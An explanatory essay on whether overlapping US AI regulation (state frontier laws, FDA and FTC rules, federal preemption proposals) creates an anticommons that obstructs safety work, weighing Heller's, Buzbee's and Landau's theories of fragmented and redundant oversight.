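# Overlapping AI rules in the United States: do many regulators block safety work and protect large firms?

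## Who regulates AI in the United States, and what an anticommons is

No single authority regulates artificial intelligence in the United States. State legislatures pass AI laws, industry regulators apply older rules to AI products, and federal agencies use their broad powers over trade and national security. One company, and often one product, can fall under several of these authorities at once. Lawmakers, companies and scholars disagree about whether this protects the public or mostly gets in the way of safety work and commerce.

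A hypothetical company in San Francisco that has trained one large general-purpose model would face three sets of rules. California's law on the most capable models requires the company to publish how it manages catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a state office. The company has also built the model into a hospital product that helps radiologists read chest scans, and it needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, before it can sell that product. It offers the model to the public as a chat app too, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, can pursue it for misleading claims about the app. None of these bodies can make decisions for the others, so if the company changes the model to satisfy California, it may have to go back to the FDA about the hospital product.

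Some critics think that if each regulator can hold up a product or a precaution, a company in this position needs all of them to agree, and a single refusal can stop a good idea. Property lawyers call this an anticommons. The critics also worry about competition, since a large firm can afford to deal with every regulator and a small one perhaps cannot. How far they are right depends on what an anticommons is and what the regulators can actually do.

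### Empty shops in Moscow

In the early 1990s, many Moscow storefronts stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Michael Heller, an American property lawyer, explained why the traders didn't move indoors in a 1998 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that privatisation had divided the ownership of each shop among different bodies, including local, regional and federal agencies. Separate bodies might hold the rights to sell the shop, receive the proceeds of a sale, lease it, collect the rent, occupy it and decide what kind of business could use it. A trader who wanted the shop needed consent from all of them.

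Heller took the word "anticommons" from Frank Michelman, another law professor, who had imagined a kind of property that nobody may use without everybody else's permission. An anticommons is a situation in which several parties can each block the use of something, so that people use it too little, as when owners who share a Moscow shop leave it empty. The better-known problem is the overuse of a commons, a resource that many people may use and none can close to the rest. For example, fishermen who share an open sea tend to take too many fish.

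Underuse is harder to see than overuse. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, a short essay for general readers, Heller points out that dying fisheries and dirty air are visible, but nobody advertises a drug that a company abandoned because too many patent owners stood in the way. He concedes that this makes the theory difficult to test, since a researcher would have to measure discoveries that never happened. The same difficulty applies to AI, because a safety evaluation that two companies decided not to run together also leaves no trace.

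Heller also distinguishes cases in which an unlimited number of people can block each other from cases in which only a limited group can. In the unlimited case, he thinks the state has to step in, either by expropriating the fragments or by creating a new form of property that lets people bundle them. A limited group can bargain, organise itself or accept a common rule, and Heller advises removing whatever hinders this cooperation. American AI regulators are a limited group, made up of fifty states, some federal agencies and a few industry supervisors. If they do form an anticommons, it is the kind that the parties can sometimes repair among themselves.

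Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, disputes the storefront story and argues that kiosks spread for other reasons. A kiosk costs less than a shop, which matters where credit is scarce, and taxes, corruption and organised crime all discouraged traders from growing large enough to need a shop. An anticommons is still possible in principle, because a shop with six vetoes over it could stand empty, but Sawers's objection shows how easily an observer can mistake having many owners for the cause of disuse. Anyone who says that overlapping rules have stopped a piece of AI safety work also has to rule out ordinary explanations, such as that the work cost too much or that the company never wanted to do it.

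Most research on anticommons concerns patents. A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents, held by different owners, and a company must license all of them to make its product. The maker of a phone that uses a thousand patented techniques needs a licence for each, and the last owner to sign can demand a high price because the other licences are worthless without the last one. In 1998 Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg, a patent scholar, warned in *Science* that biomedical research was developing the same problem, and a long debate about the evidence followed.

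The anticommons idea can apply to regulators as well as owners, since several of the parties who could block a Moscow shop were public agencies. Heller's essay warns of waste where "ownership rights and regulatory controls are too fragmented". Similar language is already used in AI policy. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, describes state chatbot laws as "a thicket of overlapping disclosure, safety, age-verification, and liability rules". But the comparison assumes that AI rules can block a product, as a patent owner can by refusing permission, which makes the product illegal to sell. If a state only requires a company to file a report, the company can carry on once it has filed. Much of what follows depends on how many AI rules let a regulator refuse permission.

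### Three layers of rules

State AI laws are the newest layer. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, sorts most of them into six fields: automated decisions about people, companion chatbots, surveillance pricing (setting a price from a customer's personal data), frontier models, nonconsensual deepfakes, and AI in licensed professions. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models; the laws usually draw the line by the computing power used in training. These are some of the main state laws, with their status in December 2026:

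- California's SB 53, on frontier developers: in force since 1 January 2026, as Center Forward (2026) notes.
- New York's RAISE Act, on frontier developers: starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.
- Illinois's SB 315, on frontier developers: also starts on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
- Illinois's HB 3773, on AI in hiring and other employment decisions: in force since 1 January 2026.
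- Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance: starts on 1 January 2027.
- California's SB 243, on companion chatbots: in force since 1 January 2026.
- Maine's LD 1727, on chatbots that customers could mistake for people: in force since September 2025, by the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026).

Sector rules are mostly much older, and few of them mention AI. They apply because the product does something that an industry regulator already supervised. Some are federal and some are state rules, since the states have always been the main regulators of insurance. All of these are in force:

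- Medical devices: the FDA must clear or approve most devices of moderate or high risk, software included, before anyone sells them.
- Insurance: Maryland's HB 820 forbids health insurers to deny care on the word of an algorithm alone.
- Credit: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges a lender who refuses a loan to give the reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision.
- Vehicles: carmakers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall.

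The last layer consists of federal agencies whose powers are not tied to one industry:

- The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices in general, and since May 2026 has enforced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove nonconsensual intimate images, deepfakes included.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers.
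- The administration has also held back particular models on national-security grounds, as Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports.

Of the three state frontier AI laws, only California's applies in December 2026, though people commonly speak as if all three did. New York's and Illinois's take effect within weeks, but Illinois's most demanding provision, a yearly audit by an outside firm, does not apply until 2028. There is therefore no evidence yet of how companies cope with all three laws at once, and claims about it are forecasts.

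Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one based on notices and disclosures. By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the 2024 act, the federal Justice Department had joined the suit, and a court had paused enforcement. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended while the state's attorney general prepared detailed rules for January. Companies in Colorado have therefore had to plan for a law that has changed once and may not be enforced on schedule.

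Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, says that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law and is unlikely to override the states soon. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, says that the federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models at all. That is right about standing rules, but Brennen reports federal delays to model releases, and an agency that can hold back a finished model has more power over it than a state that requires a developer to publish a document. Of everything covered here, those delays and the FDA's clearances, both federal, look most like the refusals in Heller's Moscow.

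Federal law can displace state law, but the absence of federal law cannot, Rubenstein explains in *Federalism & Algorithms*, a 2025 law review article on how states and the federal government divide power over AI. Until Congress legislates, most AI rules fall within a state's ordinary authority over health and safety. Rubenstein adds that the Constitution does not require regulation to be efficient.

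### How many laws, and how many bind developers

Counts of state AI laws vary by source. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that tracks legislation for corporate clients, found 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. Some published figures are slightly lower because they date from before the end of the year; MultiState's November count was 1,136 introduced and 136 enacted. Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 159 AI laws for 2025 and, separately, another 37 on data centres.

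Engine reports more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states for 2026, but enactments have not kept pace. By 1 July the states had passed 109 AI laws by Brennen's count, down from 121 at the same point in 2025, and only 29 states had passed any, down from 39. Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain part of the drop in the number of states, though he finds no simple pattern by party or by the federal broadband money a state stood to lose. The full-year total will be higher because California legislates late. Its governor signed limits on children's use of chatbots in September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*) and announced further AI laws, including worker protections, at the end of that month.

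Opponents of state regulation often cite the thousand or so AI bills, but defenders of the states fairly reply that most bills fail and that most of those that pass require little or nothing of AI companies. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) compares the figure with the nearly 250,000 bills of all kinds that state legislatures receive in a year, which makes AI's share about 0.4 per cent. It prefers a tracker kept by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which includes only bills that apply generally and to private organisations. In July 2025 that tracker held 56 bills, of which six had passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 bills that could affect private development or use of AI, of which about 20 passed.

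Of the 144 laws of 2025, MultiState classed 67 as dealing with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them. Another 27 imposed no duties on anyone, such as those that set up study groups, and 22 applied only to government bodies. The remaining 28, about a fifth of the total, imposed duties on private companies that build AI (developers) or use it in their business (deployers).

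A reasonable estimate is that between seven and fourteen of the 144 laws bind a company that trains models. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), compiled in November, lists ten under developers, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, makes eleven. Four of the eleven are doubtful. Oregon's bars anything that is not human from using a nurse's title, those from Illinois and Nevada mainly govern who may provide therapy or school counselling, and one from California removes a defence in court without creating a duty. Excluding these four leaves seven. However, a developer that runs its own chat app is also a deployer, and so may fall under three more chatbot laws, from Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Adding those to the full eleven gives fourteen. Two of the laws, one from California and New York's RAISE Act, are aimed specifically at frontier developers.

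This answers the alarm about a thousand bills, but even seven laws can obstruct a company if each of them can stop it. The mix is also changing. Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), a January post from a think tank that favours light regulation, agrees that the great majority of earlier bills were harmless but says this was no longer true by the start of 2026, when bills on liability, pricing, transparency and child safety were taking several incompatible approaches to each subject. The laws enacted in 2026 partly support this claim. Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI by July, and Illinois's frontier law followed days later. So roughly fifteen laws from the first seven months bear on companies that build or run chatbots and frontier models, about as many as the highest count for all of 2025. Meanwhile,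 the broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which would have reached far more companies, nearly disappeared.

### Redundancy, inconsistency and preemption

Overlap means that two or more regulators govern the same conduct of the same firm. The invented company in San Francisco faces less overlap than first appears. The FDA covers whether the scan reader works, California covers catastrophic risk, and the FTC covers what the company tells its customers. There is some overlap, since a false public statement about the model's dangers could break both California's law and the FTC's rule against deception. But answering to three regulators for three different activities is normal for a firm with a varied business, and critics of AI rules do not always distinguish this from overlap.

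Rules can overlap in two ways, which cost a company very different amounts. One is redundancy, in which the rules require the same thing more than once. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are close to a pure example. New York's original text differed markedly from California's, but IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York amended it in March 2026 to match, with a few differences remaining. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's note, calls the three statutes "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests the states may have coordinated deliberately. A developer can probably write one safety document and send it to all three states, which is tedious but fairly cheap.

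Rules are inconsistent when they overlap but require different things, so that meeting one does not meet the other. Illinois's audit is a mild case, because a developer that satisfies California must do more to satisfy Illinois but can comply with both. Therapy chatbots are a harder case. Utah permits a mental-health chatbot if it discloses that it is not human and follows limits on advertising and the sale of users' data. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and applies that rule to AI on the internet. The same product cannot be lawful in both states, so the company has to withdraw it from Illinois. It can still sell the product in Utah, whereas in Moscow one holder's refusal left the whole shop empty.

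Nearly all proposals to reduce the overlap involve preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. People on both sides tend to confuse its different forms. Ceiling preemption sets a federal rule that states may not exceed. In vehicle safety, for example, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if it is identical. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in place, much as a state may set a minimum wage above the federal one. A moratorium bans state rules for a set time, with or without a federal rule in their place. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules in 2025.

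A ceiling would end both redundancy and inconsistency among the states, while a floor would leave inconsistency wherever a state chose to go further. Neither would change a company's separate dealings with the FDA and the FTC unless Congress also rewrote those agencies' powers. The form of preemption also doesn't determine how strict the rules are. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, describes a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar states from regulating in that area. That would set a ceiling at roughly the level of the strictest states. A moratorium on state laws with no federal rule behind it would also be a ceiling, but one that sets no requirements for as long as it lasts.

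## The case for one national rulebook

The White House and several technology trade groups and legal scholars want Congress to write one set of AI rules and stop the states from adding to it. This is called ceiling preemption, though many supporters would apply it mainly to how companies develop models and let states continue to govern how people use them. The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for the national standard to be "minimally burdensome". That is a separate demand, because most arguments for a single rulebook would support a strict one just as well.

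*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) and *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) made the case for one national rulebook to the same House subcommittee on the same day in September 2025. Frazier studies AI law at the University of Texas, and Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

### One product for fifty states

A frontier developer trains a model over several months, at enormous cost, and then sells it everywhere. If a state law changes how the developer trains the model, people in every other state get the changed model too. Frazier says no lab can afford 50 separate training runs. In the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, he and Thierer write that even the richest labs could not train a model to two standards. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA, a trade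 association of technology companies, extends the argument to products that use the models. It says a contractor might have to certify one model for California and another for New York, and staff in California and Texas might be unable to share a tool if the two states' rules conflicted.

The argument is sound for rules about training but weaker for rules about a finished product, because a developer can change a chatbot's instructions, filters or availability in one state without training a new model. For example, a company whose therapy chatbot is unlawful in Illinois can switch it off for users there. Frazier and Thierer largely accept this, so they would have Congress govern development and leave most questions of use to the states.

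A state legislature answers only to its own voters. About one in nine Americans lives in California, so if a California rule delays a model nationwide, about eight in nine of the people who have to wait had no say in the rule. Frazier compares this with the years before the Constitution, when New York charged fees on ships that were only passing through its waters. He argues that the founders gave Congress power over trade between the states to prevent this kind of imposition.

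But benefits cross state lines too. If California's law prevents a disaster, people in Ohio are safer without having paid for the law or voted on it. A legislature that ignored outsiders would therefore regulate too little. Frazier's reasoning supports a national rule in both cases, but it doesn't show that state rules are too strict.

Few AI companies can leave the California or New York market, which gives large states their influence. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, says in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* that a national firm has to meet the most restrictive requirements of all the states at once. For instance, Illinois's yearly audit requirement will apply from 2028 to developers whose models are also used in Texas, although Texans had no vote on it.

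Thierer thinks this defeats the usual defence of state lawmaking, that states are laboratories for trying out different policies. He quotes Dan Burk, a law professor who argued in 1997 that if online services all follow the strictest state, no state can experiment with lighter rules. Thierer also quotes New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who said in September 2025 that different rules in different states were no model for inspiring innovation. Three months later Hochul signed the RAISE Act and, according to the R Street Institute article, boasted that it set the "national standard".

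Supporters of a national rulebook tend to complain both that fifty states are setting different rules and that one state is dictating rules to everyone. These complaints partly conflict, because there would be no patchwork if every developer followed California. Both can be right when states are strict about different things. A company might have to follow Illinois on audits and therapy, Colorado on automated decisions and California on companion chatbots, a combination of rules that no legislature chose. Thierer adds that dozens of states could each define terms such as "high risk" differently. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls the result a "regulatory thicket" that firms with large legal departments can get through and start-ups cannot.

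### State laws that reach beyond the state

Some supporters argue that the Constitution already forbids part of the states' AI regulation. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden that commerce even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly bars protectionism, meaning laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo for the American Innovators Network, an industry group, acknowledges that states seldom pass openly protectionist laws. Challengers to an AI law therefore have to argue that the state is governing conduct outside its borders, or that the law burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz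 (a16z), makes both arguments against recent state proposals.

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall on producers elsewhere, according to Justia's summary of *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The producers asked for what the Court's syllabus, on FindLaw, calls an "almost per se" rule against state laws with effects outside the state. The Court refused and upheld the dismissal of their suit.

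Courts can still strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. A Yale Journal on Regulation blog post describes this test, which comes from a 1970 case. Chief Justice Roberts thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have sent the case back to the lower court. Justice Kavanaugh largely agreed, the Federalist Society notes, and suggested that other clauses of the Constitution might also limit such laws.

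Frazier thinks AI falls within that remaining room. "A pig is a pig," he writes, meaning that California's pork law did not change the product itself. A farmer can also raise some animals for California and the rest as before, whereas a lab that changes its training has only the changed model to sell. He and Thierer prefer to compare AI to trucking. In 1981 the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. They describe the ban as a state treating part of a national network as its own to regulate.

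The truck case would be a good precedent against a state law that dictated how to train a model. It fits the existing frontier laws less well because they mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. That is more like asking a haulage company for its safety records than banning its trucks. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier predicted that laws in New York and Colorado would probably force labs to change their training. Both states have since moved to rules that mainly require disclosure.

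Rules for finished products may be even more likely to survive a court challenge. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. A chatbot company usually can, so on this view a state could regulate the version its own residents use.

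Frazier concedes that the law on state rules that have effects outside the state is unsettled. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also supports preemption, sees the pork decision as part of a retreat by the courts from policing such rules. When the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April 2026, its complaint relied on equal protection and did not mention the act's effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The courts are therefore unlikely to produce a single rulebook, and Thierer advises Congress not to wait for them.

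### Safety work that only the federal government can do

Someone who wants strict AI rules could still prefer a single regulator for safety reasons. Thierer points out that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials can draw on. This gap matters most when evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, because they have to know which of its answers are both correct and dangerous, and some of that knowledge is secret. Thierer would keep government oversight of frontier models but move it to Washington. He would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its parent agency in charge of frontier safety, and says Congress could give them more authority and money.

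Frazier makes a similar argument about biological weapons. He cites researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who concluded that technical defences against AI-assisted pathogens rest on unfounded assumptions. An engineered disease would not stop at a state border, so he regards defence against it as a national task that even well-meant state laws should not delay.

Foreign policy is also a federal responsibility. The App Association, a trade group for app makers, argues that conflicting state laws make it harder for the United States to present a single position in international talks on AI. For example, an American negotiating an agreement on when to pause training would need to be able to say what American developers would do. But a ratified treaty can override state law, so the problem would mostly arise before a treaty existed or with informal agreements.

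Overlapping rules could also take up safety staff's time. The people who run a company's safety tests are often the ones who can explain them to a regulator. If fifty states each asked about the same incident, those people would be writing replies when they could be fixing the fault. CCIA makes this point about product teams, which it expects to spend time on state-specific features and contract terms instead of new functions. It gives no figures for safety staff. The burden must be small for now, because only one frontier law is in force, with two similar ones about to follow. It would grow if many more states passed frontier laws and each ran its own investigations.

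In 2025, OpenAI offered to share data voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from the 781 AI bills then before the states, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*. A single federal partner could make it easier to share sensitive findings. But the offer would have replaced possible legal duties with voluntary cooperation, which a company can end at any time.

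The safety argument gives good reason to think the federal government must do some of this work. It is less clear that the states must be kept out, because Illinois can require an audit without secret intelligence. To exclude them, Thierer has to fall back on the argument that state rules for frontier labs would harm the rest of the country more than they would help locally.

### Heller on telephone regulators

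Heller himself extended the anticommons from owners to regulators in a draft article, *The UNE Anticommons* (2004), which examined what happened after Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the existing telephone companies divide their networks into thousands of "unbundled network elements" (UNEs) and rent them to new competitors. It fixed a pricing formula that Heller thought put rents far below cost, and then left much of the price-setting to state and local regulators.

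Heller argued that this arrangement could produce inconsistent rules or layers of delay. In what he called a "regulatory anticommons", each regulator "can slow down or block innovation by an investor", but none can give the final approval. He said each extra approval, like another toll on a road, made investment in broadband less attractive.

Heller also supported preemption. The FCC had overridden state and local barriers to new telephone companies, and he wrote that this part of its policy was "not a problem" and that further steps in the same direction could be valuable. He cites Thierer in a footnote to his passage on fragmented regulators. Thierer was already arguing in 2003 that telecommunications was poorly suited to state control.

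Yet Heller blames the FCC, a single federal agency, more than he blames the states. The FCC wrote the sharing rules and the pricing formula, and it chose to involve the states in applying them. Heller repeats an estimate that FCC hurdles delayed mobile phones in the United States by 10 to 15 years, at a cost to consumers of perhaps $33 billion a year. A single regulator removes the problem of many vetoes, but its mistakes apply to the whole country. Heller's evidence on compliance costs is also incomplete, since his draft has blanks where the number and cost of Verizon's compliance staff should appear.

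### The missing federal rule

The obvious objection to a national rulebook is that Congress has so far offered no rule to replace those of the states. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts at least two failed attempts at a moratorium on state AI laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI development "inherently interstate" and would bar states from regulating it, but it also asks Congress not to create any new federal body to make AI rules. It relies instead on existing industry regulators and industry-led standards, and no existing regulator has standing rules for training a general-purpose model. The national rulebook could therefore contain almost no rules for frontier models.

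One reply is that existing law would fill the gap. The International Center for Law & Economics lists negligence, product liability, consumer protection, fraud and civil rights law, which apply whether or not someone used AI. But these laws mostly provide a remedy after the harm, which is little help against a catastrophe. The Center itself says risks on that scale are a matter for Congress.

Other supporters say the gap would be brief. In the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity and its allies ask Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily while it develops a lasting framework. But companies that dislike regulation have less reason to help Congress pass that framework once the state laws are gone. Reason, which wants a national framework, said in December 2025 that the current Congress was unlikely to pass one.

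Frazier's essay in The Regulatory Review rejects the objection. He argues that if the Constitution denies a state the power to regulate beyond its borders, Congress's failure to act does not give the state that power. His reasoning is logical, but it depends on a doctrine he admits is unsettled.

The better reply is that Congress can pass the federal rule and the preemption together. Frazier and Thierer suggest in their R Street Institute article that Congress could let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation set guidelines similar to the California and New York laws. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would write the state frontier laws into federal law. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley,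 *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress has not passed it.

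## The case for many regulators

Congress has no AI rule ready to replace the state laws, and this is usually the first objection from people who want to keep them. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties told Congress that the proposed moratorium would wipe out state protections against known harms and put nothing in their place. More than a hundred civil society groups objected that it would leave companies unaccountable for harmful algorithms. In June, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the plan, and the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1.

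Some scholars would keep several regulators even if Congress passed a good law. In another post on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog, law professors Alejandro Camacho and Robert Glicksman argue that when regulators overlap, one may catch a problem that another missed. Companies have less chance to pick the regulator they like best, and an industry finds it harder to control several regulators than one. There is also some evidence that companies lobby less where oversight is dispersed. But Camacho and Glicksman add that regulators with separate jurisdictions are cheaper to run and comply with, contradict each other less, and are less likely to sit back and rely on one another.

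### How many regulators can produce too little regulation

The anticommons theory predicts that adding regulators increases obstruction. The law professor William Buzbee predicted nearly the reverse in *The Regulatory Commons*, a 2003 article. A regulatory commons is a problem that many regulators could address but none does, because each can leave it to the others. Buzbee adapts the usual story of the commons, in which fishermen overuse a shared sea, to regulators who neglect a shared opportunity to regulate.

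Suppose a model trained in California could help criminals shut down hospital computers in any state. Every state legislature, Congress and several federal agencies could respond, but the problem crosses state lines. Ohio has hospitals at risk, but the developer is in California. An Ohio hospital manager who wants a rule has to guess whether to approach the government of Ohio, the government of California or the federal government. If managers around the country guess differently, each government hears only a few complaints and concludes that the problem is not urgent.

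An Ohio legislator who takes an interest anyway has little to gain. Decisions by other governments, which the legislator can't control, could make an Ohio rule useless. It is also hard to claim credit for solving a problem that is mostly elsewhere. If the legislator does nothing and an attack follows, voters are unlikely to single out Ohio for blame, since so many others could have acted. Buzbee adds that people tend to favour the status quo, which makes action even less likely. Every legislator in the country can reason this way, which can leave the hospitals with no rule.

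Heller's Moscow trader needed approval from every office, so one office could keep a shop empty by not responding. In Buzbee's account, the activity needs no approval, so it continues if regulators do nothing. The same number of regulators could therefore produce different outcomes, depending on what happens when they don't act. Adding regulators tends to cause underuse when a product is illegal until several of them approve it. If the product is legal until someone forbids it, adding regulators can cause neglect, provided the harm crosses their borders and none of them has the main responsibility. Training an AI model is legal in every state without anyone's approval, so it is closer to Buzbee's case than to Heller's.

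Buzbee expects long periods of neglect, followed by bursts of regulation, some of it strict, after a crisis catches the public's attention. If many legislatures reacted to the same crisis at once, companies could go from no rules to a dozen different sets.

State AI laws fit Buzbee's theory only in part. Deepfakes and companion chatbots hurt people a legislator can meet, and states have passed dozens of laws about them. The catastrophic risks of frontier models are spread across the whole country, and only three states have passed laws on those. But these three acted before any catastrophe, and New York's governor took credit for a national standard. Politicians in a large state can apparently benefit from tackling a problem that is only partly theirs.

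Defenders of state regulation can cite Buzbee against the claim that fifty regulators will inevitably regulate too much, but he doesn't show that fifty is a good number. He attributes regulatory neglect partly to the lack of a regulator with primary responsibility, and for frontier models that regulator could well be federal. His theory counts most clearly against preempting state laws without a federal rule to replace them, since that would block the few governments that have acted and make nobody else responsible.

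### Landau's argument for duplication

A positive reason to want several regulators comes from Martin Landau, an American political scientist. He opened a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review* with a flight that developed a rudder problem, which the pilot offset with other features of the aircraft to land safely. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and said this was why it was reliable. By redundancy he meant any spare means of doing a job, including one that works differently from the first, so the term covers more than duplicate rules.

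Landau argued against the common view that duplication in government is wasteful. According to Doran's 2011 law review article, *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, that view still dominated academic writing four decades later. The economist Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to replace overlapping anti-poverty programmes with cash grants.

Suppose that two regulators examine the same AI models and that each misses one dangerous fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will catch nine in ten of the faults that the first missed, so only one fault in a hundred will get past both. A third such regulator would reduce this to one in a thousand. Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, used the same figures for a car with separate braking circuits, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

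Each extra regulator costs about as much as the last one but cuts the remaining failures by nine-tenths. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, explains Landau's conclusion that high reliability could be affordable. Three mediocre regulators could be cheaper than one that almost never makes a mistake.

The calculation fails if the regulators share a blind spot. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous faults and each regulator still misses 100. Both work from the developer's own safety document, which omits 50 of the faults, so both miss those 50. Each also misses 50 of the other 950 through its own errors. If those errors are unrelated, only two or three of the 950 will get past both. The pair therefore misses about 53 faults, where two fully independent regulators would miss 10. A third regulator reading the same document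 would reduce the total to just over 50, and adding more could never bring it below 50. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general rule that redundancy can never reduce the total risk of failure below the risk from the shared cause.

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois probably have this weakness, because their requirements are so alike. That similarity makes the overlap cheap for companies, but it also removes much of the safety benefit. A regulator adds more when it looks at different evidence. Illinois's outside audit, for instance, could find a fault that the developer left out of its own account.

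Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, warns of "social shirking", in which people take less care because they expect someone else to do the work. Regulators who know about each other could do the same. If two regulators relax and each misses one fault in three, both will miss one in nine, assuming their misses are independent. That is slightly worse than a single careful regulator who misses one in ten.

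Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, mathematically modeled agencies that choose their own policies or how hard to work, and found the same danger. Several agencies could be less effective than one. Duplication could still help a politician whose agencies did not share her aims, but it helped less if even one agency's aims were close to hers. So a voter who distrusts every regulator has more reason to want several than a voter who trusts one of them.

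Backups can also make people reckless. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, and engineers worried that cold weather would stop the first from sealing. Managers approved the launch partly because they trusted the second, but the cold affected both. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it released a riskier model because several states had already received its safety plan.

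Extra regulators can also wrongly object to safe products. Suppose two regulators each independently object to one safe product in ten, and either can stop a sale. A safe product then has a 9/10 × 9/10, or 81 per cent, chance of passing both, so about one safe product in five never reaches the public. Acquisition Talk gives an extreme example in which a process has 100 steps, each of which works 99 per cent of the time, and the whole process succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time.

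This is the anticommons worry in numbers, and it comes from the same arithmetic as Landau's gain. A second regulator with the power to stop a product catches more dangerous products but also blocks more safe ones. Landau's argument is therefore easiest to accept where regulators can find and publicise a fault without each having a veto. Laws that require companies to report incidents come fairly close to this.

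Governments seldom plan how their regulators will overlap. Doran traces duplicate federal programmes to congressional committees, which have overlapping jurisdictions and like to expand them. He notes that more than a dozen federal agencies shared responsibility for food safety. Nobody designed the American AI regulators to have different blind spots either, so any independence between them is partly luck.

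### States as places of experiment

Landau also thought duplication helped governments learn. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he says a plan becomes an experiment once someone puts it into effect. Without a different plan to compare it with, nobody can tell which course is best. A single national rule would not allow that comparison.

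Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis had made a similar point about the states in 1932, when he wrote that one state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. Verchick and Mendelson, in *Preemption and Theories of Federalism*, combine the two ideas and call American government "an experiment in redundancy".

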